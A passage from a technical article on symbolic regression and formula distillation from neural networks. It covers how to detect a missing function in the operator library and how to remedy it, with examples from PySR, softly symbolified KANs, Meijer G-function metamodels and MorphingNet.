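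Removing a needed function had no clear effect on success at the 1% level. In each of four runs, the search still solved 8 of the 15 problems to within 1% without the function they needed. For the four problems that required an exponential, removing it made no difference at this level but lowered success on the near-exact test by 25 points. Four problems are too few to draw conclusions about exponentials in general, but the pattern is what Weierstrass's theorem would suggest. Other terms can approximate the missing function where there are data, and the errors appear mainly in the last decimal places and outside the range of the data.

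### An energy with too many terms

In physics, symbolic regression may be unable to recover the true function even when the library has every operator it needs. In *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions*, Kanaujia, Singh and colleagues (2026) distilled energy formulas from networks trained on samples of a lattice, a grid with one number at each site. They trained a flow model, a network that can calculate each sample's probability. In their physical systems, the energy is minus the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant, so PySR could search for a formula for the energy.

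One of their systems was $\phi^4$ theory, a standard model in field theory. With $x_0$ for the value at a site and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two of its neighbors, each site contributes

$$4x_0^4 + 5x_0^2 - 2x_0x_1 - 2x_0x_2$$

to the energy. This is a polynomial, and PySR recovered all four terms, with every coefficient within 4% of its true value. It found the same terms when the researchers let the formula use 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 patches of the lattice instead of 2 × 2.

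They then averaged blocks of four sites to reduce a 64 × 64 lattice to 32 × 32, and repeated this down to 8 × 8. The exact energy function of the averaged lattice is unknown. Theory predicts that averaging creates new terms, with higher powers and between more distant sites, and in general there are infinitely many of them. A formula confined to a 2 × 2 patch can't contain them all. PySR returned a short approximation, in which the coefficient of $x^4$ shrank with each step until the term disappeared.

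To check the formulas, the researchers generated new samples from them and compared these with the averaged lattices. For magnetization, its absolute value and magnetic susceptibility, the two distributions overlapped by more than 98%. This is good evidence that the formulas are useful, but all three quantities appear to depend only on the average of the whole lattice, so a formula with the wrong interactions between neighbors might also pass.

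Kanaujia and colleagues present their results as compact approximations, not exact laws, and warn that a search that excludes important functions or interactions may find nothing more exact. Calling the result an approximation seems right for any distilled formula whose true form is unknown.

### High symbolic fidelity with the wrong functions

Symbolic fidelity is the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match. It doesn't protect against wrong functions, because the score also depends on a list of functions.

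In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard report results for two benchmark targets whose functions they hadn't supplied:

- $\log(x+1) + \log(x^2+1)$, for $x$ from 0 to 2
- $\sqrt{x}$, for $x$ from 0 to 4

During training, each curve of the network could use a constant, $x$, $x^2$, sines and cosines of several frequencies, polynomials up to the fourth degree, and a spline as a fallback. The library had no logarithm or square root.

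The median $R^2$ was above 0.99 for both targets and all three network shapes. With up to two functions allowed per curve and a tolerance of 1%, the median symbolic fidelity on the two larger shapes was between 78% and 100%. Standard KANs scored between 6% and 17% on the same measure. With only one function allowed per curve, the scores on the larger network without multiplication fell to 55% for the logarithms and 42% for the square root.

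An $R^2$ above 0.99 is less impressive here than it sounds. For the larger shapes, the softly symbolified networks had much higher fidelity than the standard KANs, which only fitted splines, but their errors were 40 to 140 times as large.

On the larger shape without multiplication, Bagrow and Bongard also trained networks with the splines switched off. These had slightly lower errors on both targets, so the spline fallback doesn't explain the good fit. Sums and compositions of polynomials, sines and cosines had replaced the logarithms and the square root.

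The scoring list held only $x$, $x^2$ and sine, so it also lacked the logarithm and square root, and the score can't show that they are missing. The score measures whether the curves are simple in terms of the listed functions, and a network can score highly by building the target from the wrong functions.

The smallest network shape makes this especially clear, because it has just one curve, which has to reproduce the whole target. A standard KAN of this shape learned the sum of logarithms with an error of about 0.00001. It scored 100% with a single function at a tolerance of 1%, even though its curve was, for practical purposes, the sum of two logarithms. A sine is enough to pass the test:

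$$1.257 + 1.914\sin(0.788x - 0.725)$$

This stays within 0.013 of the target for $x$ from 0 to 2, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. At $x = 10$ it gives 2.7 instead of 7.0, because the sine can never exceed 3.2 while the target keeps growing.

For the square root, the score failed in the opposite direction. The smallest networks learned $\sqrt{x}$ with an error of about 0.002 but scored 0% with up to two functions at the same tolerance, because none of $x$, $x^2$ and sine can match the steep rise of a square root at zero. The larger networks, which had built it less accurately from other functions, had median scores of about 78% or more.

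## Detecting a missing function and extending the library

Neither a low loss nor high symbolic fidelity shows that the library contains the right functions. Other signs are more informative, but each can also have causes other than a missing function. Even if the library is complete, a weak search, errors in the network, unsuitable inputs or a component that holds only part of a function can lead to a poor formula.

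Two controls help separate these causes. The first is to fit a flexible model, such as a spline or a small neural network, to the same table the symbolic search receives. If this fit is also poor on held-out rows, the table's inputs probably don't determine its outputs, and no new operator will help. If the fit is good, the inputs contain the necessary information, though perhaps in a form that is hard for the symbolic search to use. In the three-body experiment, a flexible model could have worked with distances alone, but the symbolic search needed the cosines as separate inputs.

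The second control is a planted formula. The researcher keeps the recorded inputs, computes new outputs from a known formula of about the expected length that the library can express, and runs the search with the same settings. If the search doesn't find this formula, it is too weak for its failure on the original outputs to be evidence that the library lacks a function.

Kanaujia and colleagues showed how easy it is to confuse the two problems. They repeated their search for the $\phi^4$ energy, a fourth-degree polynomial, after removing the ready-made powers $x$ to $x^4$ from the library. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine remained, so the library could still express the energy, but recovering it became substantially harder.

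### A Pareto front with no sharp drop

If the library is complete and the data are clean, the loss usually plunges once a formula has all its parts. In the demonstration in PySR's documentation, it goes from 0.246 to zero between complexities 8 and 10. If a function is missing, each extra term removes only part of the remaining error. The best polynomials for $\sqrt{x}$ between 0.5 and 2 show the pattern:

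| Degree | Nodes | Largest error (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.00024 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.00006 |

Every four nodes reduce the error by a factor of four to six, and no formula stands out.

Errors in the network can hide a drop in the loss by making it level off before the formula is exact. A Pareto front that flattens therefore suggests network errors or a stalled search, while one that keeps falling suggests a series of approximations.

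Evolutionary search also leaves unnecessary parts in its formulas. In *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) describe dormant branches, which the fitted constants have effectively switched off, and finely tuned terms that fit only noise. Their method looks for constants that could be zero, infinite or equal to one another and still be consistent with the data, simplifies the formula accordingly and refits it. It keeps the change only if the new formula predicts held-out data about as well as the old one. If pruning reduces a long formula to a short one, the library was probably adequate.

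Badly chosen inputs can have the same effect as a missing function. Gao and colleagues tested this with MorphingNet, whose units normally take weighted sums of the inputs. When they allowed each first-layer unit only one input, without changing the target functions or the available units, the median formula grew from 36 to 67 operations, and the network reached the target accuracy on 16 of 40 noise-free problems instead of 24.

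### Formulas that change with the random seed

If runs differ only in the search's seed and their losses vary widely, the search is unreliable and needs more time. If the losses are nearly equal, the formulas' predictions should be compared rather than their written forms. As Roy and colleagues point out, algebraically different expressions can represent the same function, or give almost the same predictions over the observed range. A missing function makes the second case more likely, since there may be many good approximations and no exact formula to beat them. But a complete library can also contain functions that fit almost equally well, such as the square and the hyperbolic cosine that pykan confused.

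If the formulas change only when someone retrains the network, the cause may be the network component being distilled. Two equally accurate networks can mix the parts of a force differently or divide one function differently among their layers.

A formula can also be stable when the library is incomplete. *Operator-induced structural variable selection for identifying materials genes* (2021) tested the iBART method on 250 noisy measurements of $x^{1.7}$, with $x$ between 0 and 3. iBART's operators could not produce the exponent 1.7. It selected $x^2$ in 98% of the simulations and $x$ in 87%, and its prediction error was close to that of the true model.

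### Patterns in the residuals

Residuals are the differences between the component's outputs and the formula's. If the formula is only an approximation, they tend to follow a pattern. For example, $(1+3x)/(3+x)$ approximates $\sqrt{x}$, but it is too high at every $x$ below 1 and too low at every $x$ above 1.

In ordinary regression, residuals without a pattern suggest that only noise remains. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to distillation, because most network components are deterministic, so the residuals are themselves a function of the component's inputs. A pattern in them could come from the underlying law or from the network's errors.

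One way to test whether a pattern in the residuals comes from the law or the network is to train a second network from a different random start and distill the same component. A pattern that recurs is more likely to come from the law, although both networks could make the same mistake, such as smoothing over the same kink. Researchers should also plot the residuals against any inputs they withheld from the search. If a force depends on velocity but the search left velocity out, the residuals may look random until someone plots them against it.

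Noise can hide small patterns in the data. In the $x^{1.7}$ example, the best combination of $x^2$, $x$ and a constant differs from the target by about 0.02 on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 10,000 data points.

### Failure on a fresh range of inputs

A substitute for a missing function often fails outside the range where the search fitted it, as $(1+3x)/(3+x)$ does for the square root. An obvious but possibly unreliable test is to feed the component inputs beyond the training range and compare its outputs with the substitute's.

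The network may be wrong there too. A ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, so it would differ even from the exact square root. A mismatch between the network and the formula therefore shows that at least one of them is wrong about the law, but not which one. When Cranmer and colleagues tested their dark-matter formula on unusually dense regions, the network did worse than the formula.

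A better test is to hold back part of the range from the search but not from the network. Suppose the network trained on inputs from 0.5 to 10. The search could receive only the rows from 0.5 to 2, which leaves the rest for testing, in a region where the network had data. If the formula fails there, the network's extrapolation isn't to blame. The formula may still have the right form with poorly determined constants, so the next step is to refit the constants on the full range. An exact formula should keep nearly the same constants, while those of a substitute will drift. The version of the fraction that matches the square root near $x = 4$ instead of $x = 1$ is

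$$\frac{8+6x}{12+x}$$

The 3 in the denominator has become 12, so it can't be a constant of nature.

### Loss when the formula goes back into the network

A drop in performance after replacing a component is the least specific of these signs, because it can have other causes. The later layers may amplify small errors, or they may have adapted to quirks of the original component that the formula leaves out. Compressing the inputs can also discard information, as happened when Tan and colleagues replaced layers of a language model. The component may also implement only part of a function.

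The researcher replaces the component in the network with the flexible fit, using the same inputs as the formula. If performance drops as much as it did with the formula, the cause is probably not the operator library. If only the formula does badly, the cause is the library, the size limit or the search.

Training the surrounding layers further may restore performance, but it can also make them compensate for a wrong formula. Researchers should therefore measure the loss both before and after this training.

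### Adding the missing function

The most direct remedy is to add the missing function to the library. In PySR this takes one line of code, but the search has to start from scratch because, according to the documentation, resuming an old search after changing the operators causes problems.

*GSR* (2022) gives a before-and-after case. The method in the paper could use $e^x$ but had no way to write $e^{-x}$, which it needed for the hyperbolic sine and cosine:

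$$\sinh x = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{2}, \qquad \cosh x = \frac{e^x + e^{-x}}{2}$$

For these two targets, the method returned Taylor expansions, which are polynomials that match a function near one point. For another target, $x\sinh x - 4/5$, the researchers already knew which function was missing. When they added $e^{-x}$ to the library, the method recovered the exact formula.

Special functions can greatly shorten a formula. With the Lambert W function in the library, the friction law for a smooth pipe, $0.869\,W(0.459\,\text{Re})$, takes only six nodes. Odrzywołek's eml operator would not help here, because W is not a calculator function.

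Adding a function to the library enlarges the search. For the small library counted earlier, which has only sine, exponential and logarithm as unary functions, adding a fourth unary function raises the number of nine-node trees from about 708,000 to about 2.5 million.

Some methods perform worse when the library contains more functions. Makke and Chawla tested a method that recovered five polynomials exactly with a library suited to them. When the library mixed polynomial, trigonometric, exponential and logarithmic functions, the method recovered none of the five, even though the correct terms were still available, and its $R^2$ fell to between 0.42 and 0.89.

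It is therefore better to test a few candidate functions separately than to add every plausible one at once. The tests should cover a wide range of inputs and hold back some data, because if ten candidates are tested over a short range, one will probably fit well by chance. Language models can suggest candidates, and in tests by Yao and colleagues these suggestions helped when the original library was too narrow.

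### Keeping a flexible curve as a fallback

If nobody can guess the missing function, the formula can include a learned curve in its place. In the softly symbolified KAN, each connection can use a spline as well as the named functions. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard tested whether the spline would replace a missing function. They removed $1/x$ from the library and repeated their $\sin(x)/x$ experiment, in which a network multiplies two curves. The network could still use $x$, sines, cosines and splines.

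All five runs fitted the data, with squared test errors below 0.00001. In three of them, one curve was a pure sine and the other was mainly or entirely a spline. The researchers compared the second curve with functions outside the library. A scaled and shifted $1/x$ matched it with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, while the best alternative they tried, $1/x^2$, reached about 0.998. A user could then add the missing function, $1/x$, to the library and train again.

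The other two runs used splines for both curves and didn't separate the two factors. The ordinary KANs didn't separate them either, although they were more accurate, with a median squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The penalty on complexity probably explains why some softly symbolified networks succeeded, since it is lower for a sine and one spline than for two splines. Training an ordinary KAN does not favor a sine in this way. But the penalty can also remove the splines that serve as a fallback. When Bagrow and Bongard made it 30 times as strong, the three successful runs kept their structure, but the other two closed both splines and failed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.31.

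This was a favorable test, since the network already had the sine and the multiplication it needed, and only one factor was missing. But two of the five runs failed to isolate that factor, so anyone using this remedy should train several networks. There is also no reason to trust a spline's result outside the range of the data.

Another fallback is to use local formulas. SLIME fits a formula to a model's behavior around a single point, using the nearest real data points and random points scattered nearby. Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani developed the method, and Tan and colleagues built it into SymTorch. On eight data sets, SLIME imitated the networks more closely than LIME, an older method that fits a linear model around each point. But a local formula is poor evidence about which function is missing, because many functions look alike over a short range.

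### Meijer G-functions

The third remedy replaces separate functions with a family that varies continuously with a parameter. For example, $x^a$ with an adjustable exponent $a$ covers $x^2$, $\sqrt{x}$, $1/x$ and all the powers in between, and would have solved the $x^{1.7}$ problem.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, used a much larger family, the Meijer G-functions. Their definition is an integral over complex numbers:

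$$G(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_{\mathcal{L}} \frac{N(s)}{D(s)}\,x^s\,ds$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a path through the complex plane, and $N$ and $D$ are products of values of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The function has $p$ parameters $a_k$ and $q$ parameters $b_k$. The numerator $N(s)$ has a factor $\Gamma(b_k - s)$ for each of the first $m$ of the $b_k$, and a factor $\Gamma(1 - a_k + s)$ for each of the first $n$ of the $a_k$. The denominator $D(s)$ has a factor $\Gamma(1 - b_k + s)$ for each remaining $b_k$ and $\Gamma(a_k - s)$ for each remaining $a_k$. The four whole numbers $m$, $n$, $p$ and $q$ are fixed in advance, while the $a_k$ and $b_k$ can vary continuously. In the simplest useful case there is one gamma function and one parameter $b$, and the integral equals $x^b e^{-x}$, which is a plain exponential when $b = 0$. Other choices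 of the whole numbers and parameters give logarithms, sines, arctangents and Bessel functions.

A symbolic metamodel is a formula built from these functions that imitates a trained model. The method draws random inputs, records the model's outputs and fits the functions' parameters to them by gradient descent. It then checks whether each fitted function belongs to a class that the user considers readable. If not, it tries nearby parameter values, and if those fail too, it uses a polynomial instead.

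Alaa and van der Schaar compared it with a standard evolutionary search on four functions of one variable between 0 and 1:

| Target | Metamodel | $R^2$ | Evolutionary search | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-3x}$ | $x^{0.000004}e^{-2.99x}$ | 0.999 | $x^2 - 1.9x + 0.9$ | 0.970 |
| $x/(x+1)^2$ | $x(x+1)^{-2}$ | 0.999 | $0.7x/(x^2+0.9x+0.75)$ | 0.981 |
| $\sin x$ | $1.4x^{1.12}$ | 0.999 | $-0.17x^2+x+0.016$ | 0.998 |
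| $J_0(10\sqrt{x})$ | a Bessel function | 0.999 | $-x(x-0.773)$ | 0.116 |

The Bessel result is the most impressive because the metamodel identified the function almost exactly, even though no one had listed it as a candidate. The polynomial version fit this target worse than a constant would, with an $R^2$ of −4.75.

The method returned a power law instead of the sine, so even when a family contains the right function, the method can return a different one over a short range. The printed formula equals 1.4 at $x = 1$, where the sine is 0.84, so it can't have the stated accuracy, and the table in the paper must contain a mistake.

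The tiny exponent in the first row appears because the exact formula needs $b = 0$ and training stopped at 0.000004. A reader can ignore this power of $x$, but a G-function with several parameters that are slightly off may have no familiar name. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) considers it very unlikely in practice that training will end on parameters that give an interpretable function, and uses trees of simpler adjustable functions instead. According to NeurIPS's published review of the 2019 paper, the reviewers appreciated the idea but were mainly concerned about the limited evaluation and whether such formulas count as interpretable.

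The family also doesn't specify how variables combine. In practice, Alaa and van der Schaar summed functions of single inputs and functions of products of two inputs. This form can't represent their introductory example, $x_1x_2(1 - x_2e^{-x_1})$, because of the term $x_1x_2^2e^{-x_1}$.

Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, instead applied each G-function to a weighted sum of all the inputs. They also proved that five settings of $m$, $n$, $p$ and $q$ cover most familiar functions, including several kinds of Bessel function, which makes fitting much faster. On real data sets, one to five terms were enough to approximate a trained model. But the terms can only be added, so a product such as $x_2\sin x_1$ cannot be represented directly.

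### MorphingNet

Gao and colleagues combined adjustable functions with weighted sums, products and several layers in MorphingNet, which they released in October 2026. It comes in two versions. One uses ratios of polynomials of the form $P(z)/(1+Q(z)^2)$, whose denominator can never be zero. The other uses

$$J(z) = \frac{e^{qL(z)} - 1}{q}, \qquad L(z) = \frac{\ln(1+\beta z)}{\beta}, \qquad q = \alpha + i\omega$$

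The network uses the real and imaginary parts of $J$ as separate outputs. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $L(z)$ becomes $z$, and $J$ gives an exponential if $\omega = 0$, a sine and a cosine if $\alpha = 0$, and a growing or damped oscillation otherwise. Other values of $\beta$ give power laws, and letting $q$ approach zero gives a logarithm. Training can move from one of these shapes to another in small steps, whereas PySR has to replace one operator with another.

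Training produces long formulas. On a standard benchmark without noise, the median formula from the first version had 59 operations and 216 constants. The program then uses a library to shorten the formula by replacing parts with named functions, merging terms and deleting parts that are no longer needed. It keeps a change only if the change doesn't lengthen the formula and the error on separate data stays below a fixed limit.

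In one case, this turned a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants into $0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of a few inputs. The 45 irrelevant inputs, out of 50, no longer appeared in the formula.

Gao and colleagues tested the shortening step on 138 trained formulas from 48 synthetic data sets. The library contained every function in the target for 104 of these formulas, and the program recovered the exact target for 96 of those. Five of the eight failures kept a tanh where the target had an exponential, so the method can settle on a wrong function even when the right one is available.

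The other 34 formulas came from targets that combine two functions missing from the library: the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve from statistics, and the Bessel function $J_0$. The program recovered none of these targets. Its approximations were still accurate, with errors between 0.00000006 and 0.0000007 relative to the spread of the outputs, compared with around 0.0001 for Operon, a fast evolutionary program.

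According to Gao and colleagues, the library determines how the program names a result, not whether it finds a structure. This is true of accuracy within the range of the data, but less so of understanding. The median approximation had 13 operations and 23 constants, and a reader could not tell from such a formula that it stands for an error function and a Bessel function. The paper acknowledges that the formula may also be very inaccurate outside the range of the data. Users who suspect that these functions are present can add them to the library and repeat only the shortening step, which took a median of 215 seconds, without retraining the network.

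The main uncertainty for distillation is data quality. The recoveries were exact to about 16 digits, which requires targets without noise, but a trained component contains errors. MorphingNet might reproduce those errors so closely that no short formula stays within the limit. Its speed would help, though, because a component can supply as many rows as the user wants. With a million rows, the faster version took a median of 4.5 minutes on graphics processors, compared with 11.8 hours for Operon on an ordinary processor.

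### Choosing a remedy

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Readability | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom function | Exact if the guess is right and the search succeeds | A short formula with familiar names | Someone can guess the function |
| Spline fallback | Good fit in all five runs on $\sin(x)/x$ | A formula with a curve to plot | The network's layout can isolate the missing part |
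| Meijer G-functions | Reported $R^2$ of 0.999 on four simple targets | Good only if the parameters land near special values | Sums of one-variable functions are enough |
| MorphingNet | Errors below one in a million with two functions missing | Long until a library shortens it | Smooth functions of weighted sums, joined by addition and multiplication |

The flexible methods can also help a researcher find the right custom function. A spline or an adjustable unit shows the missing part as a curve, and its shape may suggest which function it is. The researcher can then add that function to the library and run an ordinary search. If the guess is right, the new Pareto front should have the sharp drop that the old one lacked, and the constants should hardly change when the search covers a wider range.
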